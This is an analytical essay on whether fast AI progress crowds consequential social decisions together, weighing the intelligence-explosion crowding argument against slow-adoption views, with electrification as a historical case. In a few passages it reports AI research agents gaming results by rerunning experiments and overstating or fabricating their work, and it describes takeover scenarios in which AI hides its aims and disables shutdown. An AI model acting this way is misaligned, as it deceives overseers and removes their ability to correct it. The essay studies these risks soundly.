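# Does Rapid AI Progress Force Societies to Make Their Big Decisions Quickly?

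## What the question means and what it takes for granted

Artificial intelligence improved faster in 2025 and 2026 than most forecasters expected, and some researchers think it will soon speed up the rest of science and technology. New technologies bring new decisions. For example, once aircraft could cross borders, states had to agree who could fly over whose territory. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to do the work of human researchers could drive a century of technological progress in a few years, and that "consequential and hard-to-reverse decisions" would follow one another just as quickly. Other writers doubt that the decisions would come as quickly as the inventions, because hospitals, firms and courts take up new tools slowly and a society may not use a tool at all.

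People on different sides of this dispute often have different events in mind, such as the day a machine can do something or the day most people use it.

### From capability to decision

A capability is what an AI system, or a technology that AI helps to invent, can do in tests, whether or not anyone uses it. Deployment is putting it to use in the world, and diffusion is its spread through firms, public bodies and households. The decision that the capability calls for is a separate event from all of these.

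Suppose a research team gives a model a thousand old chest scans, and the model finds more of the tumours than a panel of radiologists does. The capability has arrived, but no patient's treatment has changed. First deployment comes when one hospital uses the model, for example by showing its reading to a radiologist who has already written down their own. Wide diffusion comes when ordinary clinics use it routinely. Before clinics can do so, regulators have to approve the model, insurers have to agree to pay for it, and someone has to connect it to each clinic's records. The adoption lag is the time between a capability's arrival and its use in a given setting.

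Decisions come at different points in this sequence. A court can decide who pays for a missed tumour after the first lawsuit. But training a radiologist takes many years, so a health ministry deciding how many to train has to guess at diffusion long before it happens. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outdo them within about five years. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), AI Forecast Ledger's running scorecard of public predictions, lists the obsolescence of radiologists among the misses. A ministry that had acted on Hinton's forecast would have cut its supply of radiologists to prepare for a change that had not come.

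Developers can also deploy AI out of public view. A developer that uses its own unreleased model to write code has deployed it without going through a regulator or insurer, so the adoption lag in AI research can be very short.

### Forced, urgent and important decisions

A decision is forced if someone has to make it by a certain date because waiting longer would remove options or let someone else decide. Many important decisions aren't forced. For example, whether a model may diagnose patients without a doctor involved matters greatly for medicine, but a country could put off deciding for ten years and might well still have the same options.

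A decision is urgent when delaying it does harm, even if it can still be made later. If the model does find tumours that doctors miss, people die each month the regulator spends on approval, and approving the model later can't undo those deaths. But the regulator can still say yes or no next year.

Suppose hospitals are about to sign twenty-year contracts giving one supplier sole use of their patients' scans. A ministry that wants to keep those records in public hands has to act before the hospitals sign. If it is still consulting when they do, the hospitals and the supplier will have made the decision for it. The ministry's decision is forced, even though the stakes may be smaller than those of diagnosis without doctors.

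A choice is forced when the effects of delaying it cannot be undone. This is different from a choice that is hard to reverse once made, which is often a reason to put it off. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse think agreements to share power after AI matches human abilities are feasible only if people work on them beforehand.

### The premise of fast growth

An intelligence explosion is very fast growth in AI capability once AI does much of the work of AI research. AI systems find a better way to train AI, which makes the next system a better researcher, so it finds the next improvement sooner. The quickest version of this loop runs on software alone, because new chips and data centres take time to build. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a podcast of 27 November, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, described a software loop in which each generation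 of AI makes better use of a fixed pool of computing power, until something like ten years of progress fits into six months. But improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so the loop accelerates only while AI systems get better at research faster than the research gets harder. Those who expect the loop to run for long expect it to end in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field.

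The question is whether societies must make their big decisions quickly if AI capability grows fast. The premise that it is growing fast is still worth examining, because at the end of 2026 the evidence for it is strong in some areas and thin in others.

Over the past eighteen months, AI has progressed faster than most forecasters expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with results and found that superforecasters, people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecast, higher than most, was that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. Models reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey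 of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize class, among the most famous in mathematics, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

Todd had also agreed with most forecasters that large effects on output and employment would not show up by now, and they have not. AI capabilities advanced faster than forecast, while the wider economy changed little. The distinction between what AI can do and how it is used also explains most of an apparent conflict with AI Forecast Ledger, where four of the five settled predictions are misses. The site collects the loudest claims, so its sample is tilted toward misses. Three of the four misses were also about use (radiologists becoming obsolete, AI writing 90% of code, and AI agents joining the workforce). The fourth, which predicted an AI smarter than any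 human by the end of 2025, was about capability.

Evidence that AI already speeds up AI research is newer and rougher. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and that about 80% of the acceleration is tentatively attributed to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders cannot check much of this because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The finding still surprised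 informed people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind because of evidence like this. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel argues from the example of mathematics, where AI became extraordinarily good at well-posed problems while showing little ability to ask deep new questions. That is a serious gap for mathematicians, who want understanding. AI companies mostly want to know whether a new recipe trains a better model, and they can find out by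 running it. On this view, AI research resembles the part of mathematics that AI already does well.

### Tests on open-ended research

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of AI research is really like that. The team took two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas of language models and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect when the data given to a model for tables has shifted from what it normally handles. The team gave an AI agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 a central question from each paper, along with six days, $3,000 of model use, time on graphics processors and access to the web. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agent's work as conference reviewers would. They gave it a two and a one on a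 scale of one to six, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering well, apart from one software bug that the team patched. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired their own computing environments and produced complete papers. But they failed at deciding what was worth doing. On the personas question, the agent set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. On the tables question, the agent discarded six approaches within fourteen hours, on weak evidence, and never tried a new one in the remaining 110 hours. The agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance, and they responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both left more than half of the model budget unspent. A second run on the tables question, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software around it, showed nearly all the same faults, though that agent used up its budget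 in just over two days.

Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's stronger Fable 5, whose abilities in frontier AI research the company had deliberately limited. They also disclose that some of the core team are known for believing that runaway superintelligence is unlikely. Most importantly, they acknowledge that nobody knows how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research of this kind. If Patel is right, a company could make a lot of progress with agents that would never get a paper into NeurIPS.

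A test by the research group Epoch AI is harder to reconcile with Patel's argument, because it set a goal that a computer can score. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report that agents running Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a training technique as good as one that humans had recently published and the models had never seen. After adjustment for training time, the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gains. Both agents reran near-identical experiments until chance produced a better number, and overstated their methods' success in their write-ups. Newer models that had probably seen the published method in training still fell short of it. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but also that progress has been "exceptionally fast".

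Other results point the same way. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) describes nine frontier agents that wrote 135 follow-up papers on open problems from US national laboratories. None of the papers met all the conditions the scientists had set, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work that was never done or gave numbers that contradicted the record. The newest models are better, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither model met Epoch's standard for an employee on real tasks from Epoch's own office. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks with checkable answers and how it performs on open-ended ones.

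Informed people therefore disagree about the explosion, though less than the tone of the argument suggests. In Patel's November debate, Erdil put the chance of a software-driven explosion over the next three years at 10 to 20%, and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo put it at more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Even that slower estimate puts the change within the working lives of many people now in office, and a one-in-ten chance of a decade's progress in half a year would be reason enough to ask which decisions it would force. The question matters even without an explosion, because AI is already improving fast enough on checkable tasks to produce capabilities faster than legislatures usually deal with them.

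### Where the positions part

Those who accept that AI is progressing rapidly can answer the question in three ways. The first is the crowding argument, made by MacAskill and Moorhouse, that fast capability growth means many consequential decisions must be made in a short period. The second is the slow-adoption reply, that most of these decisions will be spread over decades because people and organisations set the pace of AI's effects. Kapoor and colleagues share this view of what sets the pace. The third is that societies can keep control of the timetable by refusing or delaying the use of what they are able to build.

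These positions differ on how long adoption takes, whether decisions can wait until adoption is widespread, and whether a country can keep refusing. For the diagnostic model, the first question is how many years will pass between its test on the thousand old scans and its use in ordinary clinics. The second is whether the ministry has to settle training places and patient records before then. The third is whether a country can keep the model out of its hospitals once its neighbours' hospitals use it and its own patients know about it.

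## The case that fast AI progress crowds decisions together

MacAskill and Moorhouse set out the crowding argument in March 2025, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They were answering a view common among people who expect superintelligence, that only alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) needs attention now. On that view, if alignment fails, humanity loses control for good, and if it succeeds, superintelligence can solve whatever problems remain. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI would bring on many other problems quickly, and that some of them could not wait for superintelligence. Their argument comes to six premises and a conclusion:

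1. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the research effort of AI systems grows about 25 times a year.
2. AI will match the combined research effort of humans, probably within two decades and perhaps within a few years, and its effort will keep growing steeply after that.
3. Growth of that size would produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years.
4. A century of progress would bring many grand challenges, their name for developments whose handling strongly affects how well the future goes.
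5. Human thought and human institutions would not speed up as much as technology.
6. People could not leave all of these challenges to later, more capable AI.

Proponents conclude that fast AI progress would force societies to make many consequential, hard-to-reverse decisions within a few years, with less time for each than their institutions need, and that societies should start preparing now.

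### How AI research effort could grow 25 times a year

MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers who would contribute as much. To estimate its growth, they ask how many more copies of a model of fixed ability the world could run each year. That depends on how much computing power each copy needs and how much is available.

In late 2022 OpenAI charged $20 for GPT-3.5 to process a million tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. By early 2025 a better model cost about four cents per million, a 500-fold fall. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that inference, which means running a trained model, becomes about 10 times more efficient each year, and that the computing power available for it grows about 2.5 times a year. After a year at those rates, each copy of a model would need a tenth of the computing power and 2.5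 times as much would be available, so the world could run about 25 times as many copies.

Growth of 25 times is an increase of 2,400%, which is 600 times the 4% growth that is their working figure for human research effort. This is the basis for their claim that AI effort grows 600 times faster. The 600 is a ratio of growth rates, not of amounts of research. AI effort started from almost nothing, so its growth adds little to the total until it rivals human effort.

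The computing figure still looks about right. MacAskill and Moorhouse based it partly on Epoch AI's estimate that the computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown by a factor of 2.3 a year since 2019. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026 reports that total computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year, and capacity to run AI agents by a factor of 4.6. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models how many tokens the newest chips could produce and finds growth by a factor of 3.4 a year. But growth may be slowing. Epoch AI reports that the computing power added by new chips each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from about 6 in 2023. Total capacity is the sum of these additions, so its growth should also settle towards a factor of 2.5 a year.

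The efficiency figure is probably too high. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) used model prices from April 2024 to November 2025 to calculate the cost of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and software engineering. That cost fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, close to MacAskill and Moorhouse's figure. But prices also fall because chips get cheaper and competition cuts suppliers' profits. To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so sellers can't charge much more than the computing costs. After they also divided out the fall in hardware prices, the remaining efficiency gain was a factor of about 3 each year.

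Only that remainder lets a fixed stock of chips run more copies. MacAskill and Moorhouse multiplied the whole fall in price by the growth in computing power, and so counted better hardware twice. Their second reason for the tenfold figure is that effective training compute, which is raw computing adjusted for better algorithms, also grows about tenfold a year. They say that doubling it roughly halves the cost of running a model of given ability. But in a footnote they derive a weaker relation for language models, in which halving the running cost takes four times the effective training compute. Tenfold growth would then make models only about 3 times cheaper to run, which agrees with Gundlach and colleagues.

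With an efficiency gain of 3, AI research effort grows about 8 times a year based on Epoch AI's figure for total computing, or about 14 times based on its figure for agents. Both rates are well short of 25 times but still far faster than 4%.

These numbers all describe models of fixed ability. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because newer models are bigger and reason at greater length. If research needs the newest model, cheap copies of last year's model may not help much. MacAskill and Moorhouse think their figure is too low because developers would choose fewer, smarter copies where those achieve more. They also assume that research keeps a constant share of the world's inference computing, but that share could shrink if customers outbid researchers. In May, Epoch AI found that rough measures of demand for tokens were growing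 about tenfold a year, while supply was growing 3.4-fold.

### From research effort to a century in a decade

Ten times as many researchers don't make progress ten times faster. People working at the same time duplicate each other's work, and the easy discoveries come first, so later ones take more effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse use an equation from growth economics that includes both effects:

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \alpha S^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

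The left side is the growth rate of technology. *A* is the current level of technology, *S* is research effort and α is a constant. With λ set at 0.75, 100 times as many researchers make progress only about 30 times faster. With β set at 2.4, each doubling of technology cuts the growth from the same effort to about a fifth of what it was.

Research effort has grown by about 4% a year over the past century, which with these values sustains technological growth of 1.25% a year. Fitting a century of progress into a decade requires technology to grow ten times as fast. Research effort would have to jump about 21.5-fold at once, then grow by 40% a year to offset the rising difficulty of discovery. Over ten years, the total increase is about 620-fold, equivalent to roughly one doubling a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse round this up to 1,000, then multiply by ten because laboratories and experiments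 won't grow as fast as thinking does, which gives a required increase of 10,000-fold.

Their conservative scenario meets this requirement easily. It starts once AI has matched human researchers, and they assume that training runs can grow no further and that AI does not speed up its own improvement. Efficiency improves by a factor of 2.5 each year and inference computing doubles, so AI research effort grows fivefold each year, or ten million-fold in a decade. (A later passage of the paper gives ten billion, but the table and the calculation use ten million.) Under the equation, that growth produces more than 300 years of progress.

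The yearly rates in this scenario are lower than those that Epoch AI and Gundlach and colleagues have since measured, so the conclusion holds even if 25 times a year is too high. But the growth has to last for the whole decade. Doubling every year for ten years means about a thousand times as much inference computing, in a scenario where a shortage of power has already stopped training runs from growing. Companies can spread inference over many sites more easily than a single training run, but they would still need the power. If inference computing did not grow at all, efficiency gains alone would provide about a 10,000-fold improvement over the decade, which would be barely enough.

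Experiments that must run one after another are a harder problem. A trial of a drug's five-year effects takes five years, however many researchers design it. In a footnote that credits the economist Phil Trammell, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a different equation, in which extra researchers soon run out of useful work to do in parallel. Ten million times the effort then raises technological growth to 19.6% a year, still above the 15% or so needed for a tenfold speed-up. They concede that "the case no longer seems clear", especially if discoveries also get harder to make.

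The main reply is that progress is an average across fields. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology could advance enormously while drug development and particle physics lag. This would still count as a century of progress, but the decisions would be concentrated in the fields that advanced fastest. Ten years that bring a century of progress in computer science and twenty years of progress in medicine would raise a narrower set of decisions than the last century did.

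### Whether more copies make better research

The equation treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out the absurd consequence that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In Tadepalli's own model, research consists of many different tasks, all necessary, and AI can do only some of them. Running more copies of the AI speeds up its share, but the human share then limits the pace of research.

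Tadepalli gives a formula for the most research possible when AI labour is unlimited but some tasks still need people. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, research can reach at most about 370 times what humans achieve alone, which is less than the 620 times that MacAskill and Moorhouse need even before they allow for slow experiments. If AI can do 99%, the limit is about 130,000 times. To reach 10,000 times, AI has to do just over 97% of the tasks. Tadepalli built the model for AI research, and the exact numbers depend on how well extra work on one task can make up for too little on another, but the same reasoning applies to other sciences.

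MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that AI can do "almost all" of the cognitive work of research by the start of the decade they describe, so their argument depends heavily on how much of that work AI still can't do. The agents that Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested ran hundreds of experiments competently but were bad at choosing which ideas to pursue. If humans still have to make those choices, and doing so makes up more than a few per cent of research, then a century of progress can't happen in a decade, however many copies of the AI are running.

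Tadepalli also estimates how likely AI progress is to accelerate by itself, in an "explosion" that needs no new chips or human researchers. Both the share of tasks that AI can do and its efficiency have to improve fast enough. A larger share raises the ceiling on research, and better efficiency gets more AI labour out of the same chips. For an explosion, each doubling of cumulative research effort has to more than double both the ceiling and the supply of AI labour. The central estimates are 3.45 doublings for the ceiling and 1.07 for AI labour, and an explosion occurs in 49% of simulations. The model leaves out any shortage of computing power for experiments, and such a shortage could lower the odds. MacAskill and Moorhouse had also put the chance at roughly even. Their conservative scenario doesn't need an explosion, because the number of chips keeps multiplying. An explosion would mainly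 affect how quickly the century of progress happens.

### The last century in ten years

To illustrate this pace, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that all the discoveries and inventions of 1925 to 2025 arrive in the ten years after 1925. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925, and astronauts land on the moon in mid-1929. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts about seven months. Thirty countries become independent within a year as the European empires dissolve.

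If the century from 1925 to 2025 were compressed into ten years, the Cuban Missile Crisis, which took thirteen days in October 1962, would begin in late 1928 and last 31 hours. President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to respond to Khrushchev's ultimatum. Vasily Arkhipov, the Soviet officer who persuaded his submarine's captain not to launch a nuclear torpedo, would have less than an hour to do it. Robert F. Kennedy, the president's brother, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

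MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that technology would speed up but human thought would not, which they call asymmetric acceleration. If everything sped up tenfold, including people, the same events would happen on earlier dates. When only technology speeds up, the effect is like slowing people down. They compare it to living through the century at its normal pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions also have fixed schedules. In 2020 the US drug regulator held a key meeting on Pfizer's Covid vaccine almost a month after Pfizer announced its trial results, possibly because the regulator must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings.

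The missile crisis is a poor illustration of asymmetric acceleration, though, because its pace depended largely on people. Soviet leaders had to confer, crews had to sail ships across the Atlantic, and diplomats had to carry messages. Faster technology would have shortened some of this, but Khrushchev would have thought no faster than Kennedy. The crisis would shrink to 31 hours only if everyone except Kennedy sped up. The same problem applies to the thirty new states, since better technology would not have let independence movements organise and negotiate ten times faster.

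Asymmetric acceleration supports the claim that decisions would come more often. If something as consequential as the atomic bomb arrives every few years, a government faces more crises in each term of office, even if each one still lasts thirteen days. It also has less time to learn from each crisis before the next begins. The time for a single decision shrinks mainly where machine speed determines the deadline, for example if an automated military has to respond to an attack by another.

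### The grand challenges and their decisions

MacAskill and Moorhouse define a grand challenge as a development where decisions about how to handle it change the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand, on a scale from painless human extinction to a civilisation in which everyone works together for the best outcome. They describe nine, and add a tenth category for those nobody has foreseen. Where they don't name the decision a challenge raises, the table gives the one their description implies.

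| Challenge | What becomes possible | Decision it raises |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | AI systems with aims of their own outwit their overseers and seize control | How much proof of safety to demand before deploying systems that people can't fully check |
| Highly destructive technologies | Engineered pathogens, swarms of tiny drones, far larger nuclear arsenals | Which weapons to limit, and which defences to build first |
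| Concentration of power | Armies, police forces and bureaucracies of AI systems that obey one person | Whose orders these systems follow, and which orders they refuse |
| Value lock-in | AI supporters whose loyalty never wavers, unbreakable commitments, technology that shapes people's preferences | Which arrangements anyone may make permanent |
| AI agents and digital minds | AI systems that act on people's behalf, and some that may be conscious | Who is liable for an agent's harms, and what welfare protection or rights AI systems should have |
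| Space governance | Industry elsewhere in the solar system, and later the settlement of other stars | Who may claim resources in space, and who must consent to missions beyond the solar system |
| New competitive pressures | Advantages for whoever takes most risks with safety or ethics, and new means of blackmail | Which limits rivals should agree to keep, and how much of society to hand over to AI |
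| Epistemic disruption | AI that persuades people of falsehoods, and AI that checks claims and makes forecasts | Which AI tools to build and trust for public reasoning |
| Abundance | Very large gains in income | How to share the gains, and how much growth to permit |
| Unknown unknowns | Inventions and ideas nobody has foreseen | None that anyone can name yet |

### From the technology to the decision

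MacAskill and Moorhouse define a grand challenge by its importance, but important decisions can often wait. To show that decisions would crowd together, they also need to explain why each one must be made soon after the technology arrives. They do this for about half the challenges on their list, usually by arguing that someone else will act first.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's most developed case is about space. The Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so a country or company that built the first large industry in space could come to dominate everyone else without attacking anyone. Rules about who may claim what have to be in place before then, while other countries are still strong enough to enforce them. Settling other stars would be even harder to undo. Nobody could overtake a probe that left earlier at close to the speed of light. MacAskill and Moorhouse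 also think a settled star system would be easier to defend than to attack, though they acknowledge that they know of no standard treatment of this question.

They also argue that there is a deadline for preventing concentrated power. A dictator today depends on soldiers and officials who can desert. An army of loyal machines would remove that check, and a successful coup might leave nobody able to reverse it. So a state has to settle whose orders military AI obeys before it relies on such an army. Safeguards against AI takeover also have to come early, because a system might hide its aims until it had copied itself and disabled the means of shutting it down. A single release of an engineered pathogen could kill most people on Earth unless governments had already stockpiled protective equipment. One group with the pathogen could do this even if nobody else adopted the technology.

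Some of these deadlines may fall outside the crowded decade, because they depend on factories as well as inventions. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect robots to build factories that build more robots. In one of their examples, automated factories take two years to build and put three-quarters of their output into further factories, so their number doubles about every two and a half years and grows a thousandfold in 25 years. They think growth could become much faster, with doublings in months. Decisions about asteroid mining or a nuclear arsenal a thousand times larger would fall in the same decade as the research only if growth reached that faster rate.

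For other challenges, they mostly assume the deadline. They write that laws on the welfare and rights of digital minds may soon be necessary, and that early decisions could have lasting effects. They compare what could happen to AI systems with the treatment of factory-farmed chickens. If AI systems can suffer, delay would do great harm, so the decision would be urgent in the sense used earlier. But a legislature that failed to protect them at first could still do so years later, unless the businesses that profited had become powerful enough to prevent it. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't show that this would happen. Granting AI systems political rights may be harder to reverse than failing to protect them, which is a reason to decide slowly. If every copy of an AI system had a vote, whichever system copied itself fastest would gain the most power, and it could then vote to keep it.

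MacAskill and Moorhouse note that early choices about protocols and legal liability still shape the internet, and they expect the same of early choices about AI agents. This shows that early choices can last, but not that a country which waits for the first court cases will have lost the chance to choose well. If a government delays decisions about sharing the abundance AI creates, people stay poorer for longer, but it can still share out the gains later if their owners haven't become too powerful to tax. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect technology for shaping human preferences to come late, and see limited value in preparing for it now.

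### Whether AI advisers could keep up

One objection to the crowding argument is that AI would speed up decisions as well as inventions. If AI can do a century's research in ten years, it should also be able to brief a minister overnight, draft a treaty and forecast its effects. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept much of this. They suggest that rival states could use AI negotiators that exchange secrets, agree on a deal and then erase everything except its terms. They also cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, an effect that lasted a couple of months.

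They reply that good decisions would still have to wait for people to think and for institutions to follow their schedules. Societies also learn over lifetimes, by trial and error, which institutions work, and advice can't replace all of that experience. Officials may not have access to AI advice. In early 2025, civil servants working on sensitive matters in the US and Britain could not easily use the best models available to the public. Leaders may also ignore good advice, as they already do when they pick advisers for loyalty. And some challenges could arrive before AI can help with them. For example, a group might use AI to seize power before AI is good enough to help anyone prevent a coup.

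Part of this reply describes obstacles that governments could remove. A legislature can shorten a regulator's 15-day notice period, for example. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves recommend that governments train officials to use AI and change the rules that keep it out of government offices. Human understanding is a firmer limit, but leaders already decide many things they understand only in outline. Kennedy's advisers spent days weighing an air strike against a blockade. AI advisers might have set out those options in minutes, leaving Kennedy more of the thirteen days to judge them.

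Even with AI advice, a person still has to make the decision. A government could go faster by letting AI decide, but MacAskill and Moorhouse list the gradual handover of society's functions to AI among the grand challenges, because people could lose control of things they value. Both sides in a dispute would have AI advisers, and one side might use them to find ways to strike before the other could respond. If people learn that AI can argue persuasively for anything, they may also stop listening to sound advice.

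The advice may also come later than the inventions. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that AI systems could earn trust by making forecasts people can check, and that this trust would extend to questions of ethics and policy. But Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a growing gap between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. If that gap persists, AI could design a new weapon, which engineers can test, before it could give reliable advice on whether to ban the weapon.

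Both sides of the argument are weakest on how much time AI advice would save. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that technology could move ten times faster, but they don't estimate how much AI could speed up a government. If decisions arrived ten times as often and AI advisers helped ministers decide three times as fast, ministers would still fall behind, but to keep up they would need to become only about three times faster again, rather than ten.

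## The case that slow adoption spreads decisions over decades

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate how fast inventions could arrive. But an invention changes little until someone turns it into a product and people reorganise their work around it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that these later steps will take decades for AI, as they did for earlier technologies. They make this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025.

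Narayanan and Kapoor count even electricity and the internet, which transformed society, as "normal" technologies. They present slow impact as the median outcome for AI but give no probability for it.

### Four stages and what slows them

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from research to social change into four stages. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation is the building of products that use those methods. Adoption happens when a person, team or firm decides to use a product. Diffusion may also require new laws, norms and ways of running a firm. Developers learn from users what needs fixing, so slow adoption slows the next round of products.

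AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let the cars drive in harder conditions and collect better data. That loop took more than two decades, because every round put people at risk and companies could expand their trials only gradually.

Safety is the strongest limit on how quickly AI is adopted. Narayanan and Kapoor helped compile a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. One reason is that complex models fail in ways that testing doesn't reveal. Epic, which supplies records software to hospitals, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.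 The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis. Old records contain that information, but on a ward it exists only after a doctor has suspected the disease.

Regulators further slow the adoption of high-stakes uses, and Narayanan and Kapoor want regulators to extend their rules as new uses appear. They cite the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market plunge that led to new curbs on trading. Automated trading probably played a part in the crash. The example also slightly weakens their case, because automated trading had become common in a high-stakes market before those curbs existed.

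In less dangerous work, the limit on adoption is how fast people and organisations change. Anyone can open a new chatbot the day it is released, but finding out what to trust it with takes longer. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, yet it took up at most 3.5% of working hours. Much of an organisation's knowledge is also unwritten. An experienced clerk may know which supplier's invoices need a second look, but a model can't learn that from documents. Developers may have to repeat the learning process in each industry, or even in each firm, and privacy rules limit how much firms can share.

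New knowledge about people takes even longer to acquire. Finding out whether a drug is safe or an economic policy works requires trials on people, and Narayanan and Kapoor think societies probably won't, and shouldn't, let AI developers expand such experiments quickly. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis they reviewed in draft, summarizes their whole position as a prediction that there is no fast path to AI so general and intelligent that it breaks the pattern of past technologies, and a choice by people to keep human supervision and other safeguards even when dropping them looks attractive.

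Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI could automate most of the economy all at once. When machines take over a task, its price falls and people move to tasks that machines can't yet do. The set of valuable tasks keeps changing, so automation has to keep catching up.

### How electricity reached the factory floor

Their main historical example comes from the economist Paul David, who studied why electricity took so long to raise productivity. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882. By the turn of the century, only 3% of American homes had electric lighting and electric motors provided less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery, according to David's figures as reported in Faster, Please's *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*.

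Until late in the nineteenth century, most factories had one large steam engine or water wheel. It turned metal shafts that ran the length of the ceiling on every floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how this system determined the factory's layout. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. The shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were in use, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room. Belts ran between floors through holes that let fires spread.

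At first, factory owners used electricity only to replace the engine. At a textile mill in Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. In the 1890s some owners began dividing their machines into groups, each with a short shaft and its own motor. This typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel was at most about 3% of production costs, so the saving was less than 1% of the total.

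The large gains came when owners gave every machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and move them when the work changed. With no shafts overhead, they could install cranes and skylights and put up lighter buildings. In 1901 the engineering professor F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers that output had often risen by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers.

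To get these gains, an owner had to change almost everything in the factory. Giving each machine its own motor often required five to seven times as much total motor capacity as driving the group with one motor, because each motor had to meet its own machine's peak demand. Toolmakers had designed their machines to run from belts, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their products to motors. Few owners would scrap equipment that still worked. Electric motors' share of factory drive rose from under 5% in 1899 to about 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929.

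David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, show how late the gains from electrification came. American manufacturing output per unit of capital and labour had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. David and Wright attribute this to several causes besides motors. Electricity had become much cheaper, and investment in new plants was high. Mass immigration from Europe had also ended, and real industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier, so employers became choosier about whom they hired and kept workers longer.

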